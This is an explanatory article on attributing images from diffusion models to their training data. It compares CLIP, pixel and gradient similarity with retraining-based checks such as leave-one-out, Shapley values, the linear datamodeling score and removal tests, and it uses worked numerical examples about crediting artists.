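# Attributing generated images to training data by CLIP and gradient similarity, and why the rankings disagree with retraining

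## The attribution question and how answers are checked

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example, or group of examples, is responsible for something a model does. Companies often train image generators on pictures scraped from the internet, and the artists who made the pictures want to know what credit and money the companies owe them. Similarity-based attribution scores every training image by its closeness to a generated image, in raw pixels, in the output of another network such as CLIP, or in the gradients of the model's training loss. Another method is to retrain the model without some of the data and see what changes. Retraining takes much more computation, and its results often disagree with the similarity scores.

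Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, took Stable Diffusion, a public model that turns text into pictures, and trained it further on 5,000 Post-Impressionist paintings by 258 artists. Type "a Post-Impressionist painting" and the model makes one. Who deserves credit for it, and for what? One candidate is the artist whose canvas looks most like the new picture. Another is the artist whose absence from the training data would have changed the picture most. Or perhaps it is the artist whose work made the model's paintings better in general, whether or not this particular one owes them much. Nothing guarantees that these are the same person. (Everyone whose images went into Stable Diffusion before the 258 arrived drops out of the experiment altogether.)

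### Noise, embeddings and gradients

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which is to say a network that learns to undo noise. In training, the program takes an image $x$, picks a random step $t$ (usually out of 1,000), and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, more of it at later steps. The network sees the noisy image and predicts the noise. The training loss, or diffusion loss, is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over steps and noise draws:

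$$L(x;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2,\qquad x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as $t$ grows. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. The formula comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which simplified an earlier objective by dropping its weights, so that images with hardly any noise count less in training. For attribution, it matters that the formula only compares the noise with the network's prediction of it and has no term for beauty, variety or style.

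An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from an image, such that images with similar content get similar lists. Embeddings usually come from CLIP, a model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Training moves an image's embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. As a result, two images have similar CLIP embeddings roughly when similar captions would suit them both.

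Cosine similarity is the standard measure of closeness here. It is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as arrows. It equals 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the first list to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on the arrows' directions, not their lengths.

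A gradient is also a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss on an image rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. If two images have gradients that point in the same direction, a small enough training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. This is the intuition behind gradient similarity. Lin and colleagues froze Stable Diffusion and trained a small add-on with 5.1 million parameters, so a single painting's gradient has 5.1 million entries.

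### One picture or the whole model

People often confuse two questions about attribution. The first is which training images shaped a particular generated picture. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) measure this in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*. They add noise to the picture and record the model's diffusion loss on it, then do the same with models trained without part of the data. If the loss goes up when certain images are missing, those images mattered to the picture. The loss is a stand-in because it measures how well the finished picture fits what the new model has learned, and a model could fit the picture quite well without ever producing it.

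The second question is which contributors raised or lowered some quality metric of the model's outputs as a whole. A contributor is a person, brand or institution that supplied a group of training images, which is treated as one unit. The contributor is an artist in the case above, and in another of Lin and colleagues' experiments it is a labeller whose job was to remove wrong pictures from one class of photographs. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) also uses fashion brands as contributors, and defines a brand's contribution as all the images with the brand's name in the prompt.

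The same training images can deserve high credit for aaparticular picture and negative credit for the model's overall quality. Suppose the training set includes forty muddy brown canvases by one artist. When the model generates a muddy brown picture, every method attributes it to those canvases, probably correctly. But the canvases may also lower the average appeal of the model's output. Similarity alone doesn't show whether a training image helps or harms the model, so a similarity score that works well for attributing individual pictures may be useless for measuring effects on quality.

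*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which proposes a faster attribution method, warns that attribution scores do not by themselves establish copying or a right to compensation.

For the second question somebody has to choose the quality metric. These five recur in the experiments:

- Inception Score (higher is better) comes from an image classifier, and rises when the classifier is sure about each generated picture and the pictures cover many classes.
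- FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better), compares the mean and spread of network features in generated pictures with those in real ones.
- Aesthetic score (higher is better) is the output of a small model on top of CLIP embeddings that predicts how pleasing people find a picture on average.
- Diversity (higher is better) measures how much generated pictures differ from one another.
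- LPIPS (lower is better here) is a distance between generated and training images in the features of a neural network, which tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixels do.

Metrics with the same name can be computed differently. Lin and colleagues generate 50 paintings and take the 90th percentile of their aesthetic scores, on the theory that a user keeps only the best ones, while Lu and colleagues take the mean over 150. An artist whose work pushes the model towards a few excellent paintings and many dull ones could raise the 90th percentile and lower the mean. The two papers also measure diversity differently. Lin and colleagues sort generated faces into 20 clusters and compute the entropy, which is highest when the faces are spread evenly across the clusters. Lu and colleagues compare 300 random pairs of images and average one minus their structural similarity.

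### What happens when the data goes missing

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) describe judging the top matches by eye as a useful sanity check, but a subjective and unreliable one, because the visual similarity of two images does not fully capture the influence of one on the other. Checking a similarity score this way is also circular, because the viewer is also judging similarity.

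The alternative is to retrain models on different subsets of the data, compare them, and treat the differences as the ground truth that the scores should have predicted. "Retraining" covers several procedures. Lu and colleagues train from scratch only for their simplest case, 10,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 20 classes. For the paintings and the fashion images, they start from an existing model and repeat only the last stage of training, so anything that model had already learned about Post-Impressionism remains when an artist's work is removed from the data for that stage.

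Leave-one-out is the simplest comparison. Write $F(\theta)$ for the quality metric of a model with parameters $\theta$. Train once on everything and once without contributor $i$, and the leave-one-out value is

$$F(\theta_{\text{all}})-F(\theta_{\text{all without }i}).$$

Leave-one-out estimates what a company would lose if one artist withdrew, which a company might really want to know. It has two weaknesses. The first is that the effect may be too small to detect. With 258 artists and 5,000 paintings, the average artist supplies about 19, and the effect of losing 19 paintings may well be smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. The second is that it can miss the contribution of artists whose work is similar. Suppose artists A and B paint almost identically, so that including either or both raises the metric by 4 points, while a third artist, C, always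 adds 2. Removing only A or only B doesn't change the metric, so leave-one-out gives each of them 0 points and C 2, although the full model scores 6 points higher than a model trained without any of them.

The Shapley value, which the economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the gains of cooperation, deals with redundancy by averaging over all the combinations a contributor could join. For $n$ contributors, the value of contributor $i$ is

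$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\Big(F(\theta_{S\cup i})-F(\theta_S)\Big),$$

where $S$ runs over every group of the other contributors, including the empty one. An easier way to read it: let the contributors arrive in a random order, retrain after each arrival, note how much each one added, and average over all orders. In the example, A arrives before B half the time and adds 4, and arrives after B the other half and adds nothing, so A's value is 2. B's is also 2, and so is C's. The three values add up to the full 6 points.

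That last property, called efficiency, is one of the axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value. The others are that interchangeable contributors get equal values, that a contributor who never changes anything gets zero, and that values for a sum of two metrics are the sums of the values for each. Lin and colleagues grant that efficiency may matter little for finding bad data, which requires only a ranking. They argue that it matters when payments are based on the values, because the shares then add up to what people are paying for. One objection is that the Shapley average gives weight to models trained on three artists, which nobody intends to build. Leave-one-out and Shapley are both legitimate definitions of "contribution", and a score that matches one may not match the other.

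Computing time largely determines which methods are practical. An exact Shapley calculation needs a model for every subset of contributors, and 258 artists have about $4.6\times10^{77}$ subsets. Lin and colleagues needed about 197 minutes to retrain on one subset of the painters and generate the pictures to score. At that rate, even leave-one-out takes 35 days for all the artists if run sequentially. Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets or look for shortcuts. *Bergson* (2026), which documents an open-source attribution library, describes the usual shortcut, which is to estimate the effect of removing each example separately and assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum. The example of artists A and B shows how this assumption can fail.

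### The linear datamodeling score

A check on an attribution method should not require the exact value of every contributor. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for this purpose. They reasoned that if a method correctly identifies which data matters, it should predict the result of training on a different selection of the data.

1. Compute an attribution score for every training example or contributor.
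2. Draw many random subsets of the data, all of the same size, for instance half of it.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of its members. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. Train a model on each subset and measure the result.
5. Rank the subsets by prediction and by measured result, and compute the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings.

In an invented example, a similarity method gives four painters, A, B, C and D, scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose someone trains a model for each of the six possible pairs of painters and measures each model's aesthetic score.

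| Painters in the training set | Sum of scores | Rank by sum | Measured aesthetic score | Rank by measurement | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.6 | 1 | 5.1 | 5 | 16 |
| A, C | 1.3 | 2 | 5.6 | 2 | 0 |
| A, D | 1.2 | 3 | 5.3 | 4 | 1 |
| B, C | 1.1 | 4 | 5.4 | 3 | 1 |
| B, D | 1.0 | 5 | 5.0 | 6 | 1 |
| C, D | 0.7 | 6 | 5.7 | 1 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 44. With $m=6$ subsets and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

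$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times44}{6\times35}\approx-0.26.$$

Papers usually report this as a percentage, so the method's LDS is −26%. A value of 100% means the predicted order is correct, zero means the scores carry no information about the order, and a negative value means that following them is worse than guessing. The method scored A and B highest, but the model trained on those two came second to last. If another method gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6, the sums, in the order of the table, become 0.6, 1.4, 1.1, 1.0, 0.7 and 1.5. The squared differences then add up to only 4, and the LDS is 89%.

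The LDS tests only whether a method ranks the subsets correctly. Adding 10 to each of the second method's scores raises every subset's sum by 20, so the ranking and the LDS don't change. If the painters were paid in proportion to their scores, though, C's share would fall from 43% to 26% and B's would rise from 5% to 24%. A high LDS is therefore evidence that a method ranks the subsets about right, but not that its scores are suitable for setting payments.

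The LDS is calculated differently for the two attribution questions, so a score of 20% on one is not comparable to 20% on the other. For a single picture, the subsets are random selections of training images, the measured result is the diffusion loss on that picture, and the reported score is usually an average over many pictures. For contributors, each subset includes or leaves out whole artists or brands, and the measured result is a quality metric.

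Even a good method should not be expected to score 100%. Training is random, so some of the measured order is due to chance, which is why Zheng and colleagues train three models on every subset and average the results. The sum in step 3 also assumes that contributions add, which limits every method's score when painters duplicate or complement each other. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models give a stable score. Lin and colleagues use 100 subsets at a time, containing a quarter, a half or three quarters of the contributors, and repeat this with three independent sets. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) accepts the LDS as a principled measure for research but describes it as requiring far too much computation for tuning a method in practical use.

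A more basic objection is that the LDS needs a single number to predict, and some attribution questions do not have one. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) examines which training images support one factor in a generated picture, such as its style. It argues that adding up scores can understate the images that carry the factor, and instead checks whether the top-ranked images contain it. That is a reasonable test for finding examples of a style, but it cannot show that the model needed them. The paper reserves the LDS for questions about a single measured quantity and describes retraining on subsets as a useful complement.

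### The removal test

The removal test is cruder and easier to explain to an artist. It removes the top-ranked training data, retrains the model, and checks whether the result changes as the ranking implies. For single pictures, Zheng and colleagues delete the 1,000 training images with the highest scores, retrain, and generate again from the same random seed, so that both models start from identical noise. They then compare the two pictures by pixel distance and CLIP similarity. As a control, they delete 1,000 random images, because any deletion changes the picture somewhat.

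For contributors, the outcome is the relative change in the quality metric, $(F_{\text{after}}-F_{\text{before}})/F_{\text{before}}$. Removing the top contributors should lower the Inception Score and raise FID, where lower is better. Lu and colleagues also remove the bottom of the ranking, which should do little harm and might even help. Testing only the top would miss the flaw in a method that ranks some important contributors at the top and equally important ones at the bottom.

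The removal test checks the part of a ranking that people are most likely to act on, whereas the LDS uses random mixtures of the training data. It also gives the size of the effect in units of the metric, not just an order. But each method produces its own list of data to delete and so needs its own retrained models, while models retrained on one set of random subsets can be used to compute the LDS of any number of methods. Lin and colleagues therefore ran the removal test only on the method with the best LDS in each category, which left out the weaker similarity scores in their comparison.

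## How CLIP, pixel and gradient similarity scores are computed

Pixel, CLIP and gradient similarity all use the same formula. A program turns the generated picture $\hat x$ and a training image $x_j$ into two lists of numbers, $h(\hat x)$ and $h(x_j)$, and takes the cosine between them:

$$s(\hat x,x_j)=\frac{h(\hat x)\cdot h(x_j)}{\|h(\hat x)\|\,\|h(x_j)\|}$$

The three scores differ only in the choice of $h$. Zheng and colleagues also try using the numerator alone, which is the dot product. It gives a training image a higher score when its vector has a larger magnitude, even if the vector's direction is no closer to that of the generated image's vector.

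### Pixels and CLIP embeddings

For raw pixels, $h(x)$ is the image itself. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so the list has 3,072 entries. This method needs no second network, and its failures are easy to predict. With black as 0 and white as 1, shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel lowers its cosine with the original from 1 to 0, though hardly anyone could tell the two patterns apart. A plain grey square and a plain white one have a cosine of 1, because one list is a multiple of the other. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism of pixel-by-pixel distances in general, and add that they carry no information about which objects are in the picture. For paintings made with Stable Diffusion, Zheng and colleagues replace the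 pixels with the compressed encoding that the model works on internally, so "raw pixel" is a loose name there.

For CLIP similarity, $h(x)$ is the output of CLIP's image encoder. CLIP also has a text encoder, which attribution doesn't use. CLIP's training compared images only with captions, so the embedding is less likely to capture details that captions seldom mention, such as the direction of the brush strokes.

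The program runs every training image through the encoder once and stores the embeddings. It then encodes each generated picture, computes the cosine between its embedding and every stored one, and sorts the training images by cosine. With 5,000 paintings and 50 generated pictures, this requires 5,050 encoder passes and 250,000 cosines, and the cosines take almost no time.

This calculation does not use the image generator. Someone could compute the CLIP similarity between a generated image and a painting made a year after the generator's training ended, and would get an ordinary score.

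Similarity scores can come from encoders other than CLIP. For their experiment on the diversity of generated faces, Lin and colleagues also use the image encoder of BLIP-VQA, a network that answers questions about pictures. They sort the generated faces into clusters and measure the distance from each training photograph to the centre of each cluster, so they compare photographs with types of generated face rather than with individual images.

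### Gradient similarity

Charpiat and colleagues wanted to measure similarity with the network under study rather than a second network built to imitate human perception. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the network's output for an image $x$, and suppose for now that it is a single number. They considered how much the output for another image, $x'$, would change if a training step adjusted the parameters just enough to raise $f_\theta(x)$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$.

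The smallest adjustment that does the job is $\delta\theta=\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)/\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\|^2$, and it changes the output for $x'$ by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')}{\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\|^2}.$$

If the fraction is large, any small training step that changes this network's output for the first image also changes its output for the second. In that sense, the two images are similar for this network.

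The fraction is asymmetric, though. Suppose a network has two parameters and the gradients are (3, 4) for $x$ and (8, 6) for $x'$. Raising the output for $x$ by 0.1 raises the output for $x'$ by 0.192, but raising the output for $x'$ by 0.1 raises the output for $x$ by only 0.048. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine, which is 0.96 in either direction. Charpiat and colleagues prove that for a network with one output and a standard final layer, a cosine of exactly 1 implies that the outputs for the two images are equal.

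Researchers who attribute generated images credit this measure to Charpiat and colleagues, but they take the gradient of the training loss, whereas the original takes the gradient of the network's output. Using the loss is more practical because it is a single number. A network that predicts the noise in a 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 outputs, so the original definition produces a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix for every pair of images.

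Charpiat and colleagues had considered loss gradients and argued against them. Their first objection is that the result then depends on the training criterion as well as on the network. The second concerns noisy labels: by the end of training, most of the remaining error is label noise that the network could not fit, and this error points in random directions. That worry seems to carry over to diffusion models rather directly. Zheng and colleagues write out the gradient of the diffusion loss as

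$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\,2(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^\top\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta\,\big],$$

which is the gradient of the outputs, weighted by the errors. In diffusion training the "label" is itself random noise, and even an excellent model cannot recover it exactly. The calculation relies on averaging to cancel the randomness, and it doesn't average over very much.

The usual procedure, as Zheng and colleagues and Lin and colleagues run it, goes like this:

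1. Take the finished model with its final parameters, $\theta^*$.
2. Choose 100 of the 1,000 noise levels, evenly spaced. (A cheaper version uses 10: steps 1, 101, 201 and so on up to 901.)
3. At each chosen level, add one random draw of noise to the training image, let the network predict it, and record the squared error. Average the errors over the levels.
4. Compute the gradient of that average with respect to every trainable parameter.
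5. Multiply the gradient by a random matrix $P$ to shrink it to $k$ numbers. The result is $h(x)=P^\top\nabla_\theta L(x;\theta^*)$.
6. Do the same for the generated picture and take the cosine.

In step 6 the program treats the generated picture like a training image. It adds fresh noise to the finished picture and measures how well the model predicts that noise. The score does not depend on the starting noise or the intermediate stages from which the model produced the picture.

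Step 5 reduces storage. The model that Lin and colleagues train on small photographs has 35.7 million parameters. At four bytes a number, one gradient takes up about 143 megabytes, and the gradients of all 10,000 photographs would take up 1.4 terabytes. They project each gradient down to 4,096 numbers, or 16 kilobytes, which brings the total to about 160 megabytes. (For faces and paintings they keep 32,768 numbers.) Each projected number is a random mixture of all the numbers in the original gradient, and this roughly preserves the angles between gradients. With $k$ numbers kept, the typical error in a cosine near zero is $1/\sqrt{k}$, so about 0.016 with 4,096 numbers and 0.006 with 32,768. This error is harmless if the cosines are widely spread, but if thousands of training images have cosines within a hundredth of one another, the projection alone will change their order.

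The noise draws also add randomness. With one draw per level, rerunning with new noise gives a somewhat different gradient, so even an image's cosine similarity with itself across the two runs would be below 1.

Several other attribution methods start from the same gradients. TracInCP, which Zheng and colleagues include, averages the dot products from four checkpoints saved during training. Influence functions and TRAK correct the dot product for the curvature of the loss.

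### GMValuator

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *GMValuator*, built a complete valuation method on similarity and gave reasons why similarity should work. They first describe problems with the alternatives. Image generators have no accepted performance measure comparable to a classifier's accuracy, and rankings of training data change with the measure. Retraining takes too much computation. Influence functions need computationally heavy curvature calculations, and each existing version for image generators fits only one type of model. Yang and colleagues want a method that works for any generator without retraining and gives unbiased results that agree with what people already know about the images.

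They argue that a generator is trained to minimize the distance between its output distribution and the training distribution, so if training succeeds, we can regard the generated pictures as draws from some part of the training distribution. The nearest training images would then show which part.

They also give a formal version, which describes each image by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it shows a hat. The true contributors, $S^*$, are the $K$ training images from which an optimal generator, trained on them alone, would best reproduce the attributes of the generated pictures. A classifier learns to recognise the attributes from $S^*$. For any other candidate set, $T$, the theorem bounds how much worse this classifier does on $T$ than on $S^*$. The bound is a constant times the sum of two distances to the generated pictures, one from $T$ and one from $S^*$. The second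 distance is close to zero by the definition of $S^*$, so choosing $T$ close to the generated pictures keeps the difference small.

"Contributors" are defined here as images that would be enough to produce such pictures, whereas retraining without an image tests whether that image was necessary. The theorem bounds an error in recognising attributes, so a set with the right mixture of hats and spectacles satisfies it even if training without those images would not have changed the model's behaviour.

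Yang and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on two groups of aeroplane photographs. They trained a generator on one group only, then calculated values for the photographs in both. The photographs used in training had an average value of 1.63, and the others 0.32. With a diffusion model, the averages were 0.37 and 0.03. These differences are large, but the test was easier than a random split would have been, because they drew the two groups from non-overlapping parts of a map of the photographs' embeddings. A generator trained on one kind of aeroplane picture will naturally make more of that kind.

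The method itself works one generated picture at a time. It uses CLIP embeddings, compressed further for speed, to find the $k$ training images most similar to generated picture $g$. It then measures the distance $d_{jg}$ to each of them with LPIPS or with DreamSim, a newer measure of the same kind. A softmax turns the distances into shares, and a quality score $q_g$ between 0 and 1 scales them:

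$$V_{jg}=q_g\,\frac{e^{-d_{jg}}}{\sum_{l\in\mathcal P_g}e^{-d_{lg}}}\quad\text{for } j\in\mathcal P_g,\qquad V_{jg}=0\ \text{otherwise.}$$

Here $\mathcal P_g$ is the set of $k$ neighbours. The value of training image $j$ is the sum of $V_{jg}$ over all generated pictures.

Suppose $k$ is 3, the distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the picture's quality is 0.8. The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.819, 0.741 and 0.549, so the shares are 39%, 35% and 26%. Multiplying the shares by the quality gives the three images 0.31, 0.28 and 0.21.

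The quality score comes from MANIQA, a network that rates qualities such as sharpness and composition. Yang and colleagues added it because each picture's shares add up to 1, so a full unit of credit would otherwise be distributed even for a botched picture that resembles nothing in the training set. The score only partly solves this problem, because a sharp, attractive picture that resembles nothing in the training set still has a high $q_g$, and nearly full credit for it goes to images that have little to do with it. Values also can't be negative, so resembling bad pictures can only push the value of the forty muddy brown canvases towards zero, and the method can't record that they made the model worse.

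The softmax is also very flat. Lu and colleagues run GMValuator with LPIPS and $k=50$. If the distances lie between 0 and 1, the largest share is at most $e$, or about 2.7, times the smallest. If the model reproduces a training image exactly, at distance 0, and the other 49 neighbours are all at distance 1, the copied image gets $1/(1+49e^{-1})$, or 5.3%, of the credit, and the other 49 divide the rest.

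To test GMValuator, Yang and colleagues check whether the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the generated image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 77% of the top 30 do when DreamSim measures the distances, compared with 56% for CLIP embeddings alone. They run a similar check on faces with attributes such as hats and glasses. Both checks mostly confirm that images similar by one measure are similar by another. In a third, more informative test, they add 100 noisy images to a training set of handwritten digits, and GMValuator ranks these images lower than an influence-based method does. A fourth test measures speed. None of the four tests involves retraining a model without the images that GMValuator ranks highest.

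### From image scores to contributor scores

Every score so far links one training image to one generated picture. To credit an artist for the model's output as a whole, Lin and colleagues first average each training image's score over the $m$ pictures that the model generated:

$$\bar s_j=\frac1m\sum_{g=1}^{m}s(\hat x_g,x_j).$$

An aggregation rule then combines the averages of all the images $C_i$ that contributor $i$ supplied:

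$$\tau_i^{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{j\in C_i}\bar s_j,\qquad \tau_i^{\max}=\max_{j\in C_i}\bar s_j,\qquad \tau_i^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{j\in C_i}\bar s_j.$$

Lin et al. and Lu et al. both combine similarity scores by taking the mean and the maximum, but they sum the scores from influence functions and TRAK. Summing those scores is justified under the usual assumption that the effects of single images add up. A cosine doesn't estimate an effect, so its definition doesn't determine which rule is right.

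The choice matters a good deal. In an invented example, Ines supplied three paintings of the same orchard, with average scores of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. Marten supplied thirty paintings of various subjects. One scores 0.90, and the other 29 average 0.55.

| Rule | Ines (3 works) | Marten (30 works) | Ranked first | Ines's share if pay follows the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.56 | Ines | 56% |
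| Maximum | 0.72 | 0.90 | Marten | 44% |
| Sum | 2.13 | 16.85 | Marten | 11% |

The mean and the maximum reverse the ranking, although nobody has touched a painting or recomputed a cosine.

The maximum favours Marten because it uses only his best match, and a large, varied collection is more likely to contain a close one. This is true even if his work isn't closer in general. If all 33 scores came from the same distribution, Marten would have a 30/33, or 91%, chance of having the highest. Adding an image can never lower a contributor's score under this rule, so contributors can raise their scores by adding many images, even if most are irrelevant.

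Under the mean, Marten's 29 ordinary paintings lower his score. If he withdrew them and left only the one that scores 0.90, his mean would rise from 0.56 to 0.90 and he would overtake Ines, even if the model had learned a lot from the withdrawn paintings. Ines benefits because her collection is small and all of its works are about equally close to the model's usual output. If her three paintings were nearly identical but far from that output, she would rank last.

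Chance also tends to move the mean score of a small collection further up or down than that of a large one. If the scores of individual works are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their mean is about 0.058 for three works and about 0.018 for thirty. Among many artists of equal merit, those with few works will therefore tend to appear at the top and bottom of a ranking by mean score.

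If most of the cosines are positive and of similar size, their sum is roughly proportional to the number of paintings. Marten's total is eight times Ines's mainly because he has ten times as many paintings.

The rules can disagree even when all collections are the same size. In the experiment with labellers, Lin and colleagues have 20 classes of 500 photographs each. The mean and the sum must therefore rank the classes identically, but the maximum can still rank them differently, because one class may contain a single very close photograph while another is moderately close throughout.

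The order of averaging and taking the maximum also affects an artist's score. Suppose a model generates a seascape and a portrait, and an artist supplied two paintings, one matching each picture. Each painting scores 1 against the picture it matches and 0 against the other. Averaging over the generated pictures first gives each painting 0.5, so the artist's maximum is 0.5. Taking the artist's best match for each generated picture and then averaging gives 1. Averaging first therefore puts artists whose works closely match different pictures at a disadvantage compared with artists who have one work moderately similar to all of them.

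The maximum seems to suit the complaint that a model relies on one particular painting, the mean a claim about an artist's typical style, and the sum a claim about how much material an artist supplied. The LDS then adds up the contributor scores, whichever rule produced them. With the mean or the maximum, an artist with three paintings therefore adds as much to the predicted result as an artist with thirty who has the same score.

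### What each score needs and costs

| Score | Needs the generator's parameters? | Other networks | Main work per training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | No | None | None beyond loading the image |
| CLIP similarity | No | CLIP's image encoder | One pass through the encoder |
| GMValuator | No | CLIP, LPIPS or DreamSim, MANIQA | One pass through CLIP, plus a distance each time the image is among the neighbours |
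| Gradient similarity | Yes | None | A forward and backward pass at each of 100 noise levels |

All four scores require the training images and the generated pictures. The ones that don't require the generator's parameters are useful to outsiders. An illustrator, for example, can compute the CLIP similarity between her own drawings and a picture from a commercial generator without the company's help. To find out how she ranks among all the contributors, she would still need the rest of the training set, which companies often keep private. Only someone who has the model can compute gradient similarity.

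CLIP similarity takes little compute. GMValuator's running time depends on the distance measure. Yang and colleagues compare it with VAE-TracIn, an influence-based method for another type of generator. On handwritten digits, GMValuator is about 190 times faster per generated picture with CLIP alone and 28 times faster with DreamSim. On small colour photographs, it is only about four times faster with DreamSim. In the test with noisy digits, the DreamSim version took 17% longer than the influence-based method it was compared with.

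Gradient similarity takes less computation than repeated retraining, but it can take nearly as much as training the model once. On the small photographs, Lin and colleagues train for 20,000 steps with 64 images per step, so the network processes 1.28 million images. Computing gradients for 10,000 photographs at 100 noise levels means processing a million. The gradients take about half as much computation as a training run for the painters, and about 7% as much for the 895 photographs of celebrities. Zheng and colleagues consider it unrealistic to compute gradients at all 1,000 noise levels.

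Similarity scores require processing the training images only once, while retraining has to start again for every subset. Each new picture then needs one pass through an encoder, or one gradient, and a quick comparison with the stored values for the training images. A company could therefore attach a list of credited artists to every picture as a customer generates it, which no method that retrains for each picture could do.

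## What theory says a similarity score leaves out

Similarity scores take little compute because they omit most of the steps needed to predict what retraining would do. A short derivation shows which steps gradient similarity omits. CLIP similarity does not appear in the derivation because it uses nothing from the generator.

### From one training step to a dot product

Suppose training takes one more step on a training image $x$. The parameters move against the gradient by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$, so the new parameters are $\theta'=\theta-\eta\nabla L(x;\theta)$. If the step is small, the loss on a generated picture $\hat x$ changes by roughly its own gradient times that movement:

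$$L(\hat x;\theta')-L(\hat x;\theta)\approx\nabla L(\hat x;\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)=-\eta\,\nabla L(\hat x;\theta)\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta).$$

With gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) and a learning rate of 0.01, the dot product is 24 and the loss on the picture falls by 0.24.

TracIn (2020) adds up these changes over every step in which training used the image. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends it to image generators and explains that 3 to 20 saved checkpoints are usually used in place of the whole training run. Gradient similarity uses only the last checkpoint, so it estimates how one more step on a painting would change the finished model, whereas the painter wants to know what all the earlier steps did. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter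 separately, so the dot product only roughly approximates the effect of even a single step of their training.

### Curvature

An influence function estimates where training would have ended without the image. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the $n$ training images cancel out. Take away image $j$, with gradient $g_j$, and the rest no longer cancel, so the parameters move until they do. How far they move depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. The new balance requires $H\,\Delta\theta=g_j/n$, so the loss on the generated picture, whose gradient is $\hat g$, rises by about

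$$\frac1n\,\hat g^{\top}H^{-1}g_j.$$

Gradient similarity leaves out the inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a test of influence functions on language models, describes this as setting the Hessian to the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction.

That assumption can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The generated picture's gradient is (1, 1).

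| Training image | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Influence (without the factor $1/n$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| B | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.2/10 + 0.6/0.1 = 5.98 |

Similarity ranks A first, but removing B would do about sixty times as much damage. This is because A affects only the first parameter, which the rest of the training data constrains tightly, while B mostly affects the second, which hardly anything else constrains. In a real model, a flat direction like the second parameter might matter only for a rare subject, and the few paintings of that subject would then have a large influence.

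Both rankings are correct, but at different points in training. Suppose we delete an image and continue training from the old parameters with a learning rate of 0.1. After one step, the loss on the picture has risen by 0.10 if we deleted A and by 0.04 if we deleted B, in proportion to the dot products. The increases are 0.10 and 0.16 after three steps, and 0.10 and 3.78 after a hundred. Deleting B eventually matters more because the parameters keep drifting along the flat direction, after they have settled along the steep direction that determines A's effect.

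Real training usually stops before the flat directions have settled, so the full inverse can exaggerate them. It is also numerically unstable when some curvatures are close to zero. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a constant to every curvature. Adding 10 in the example changes the influences to 0.050 for A and 0.049 for B, which puts A ahead again. Raising the constant moves the method from an influence function towards plain gradient similarity. Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) report in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* that some methods fail outright when the constant is too small. Tuning it properly means retraining many models, which these methods are supposed to avoid.

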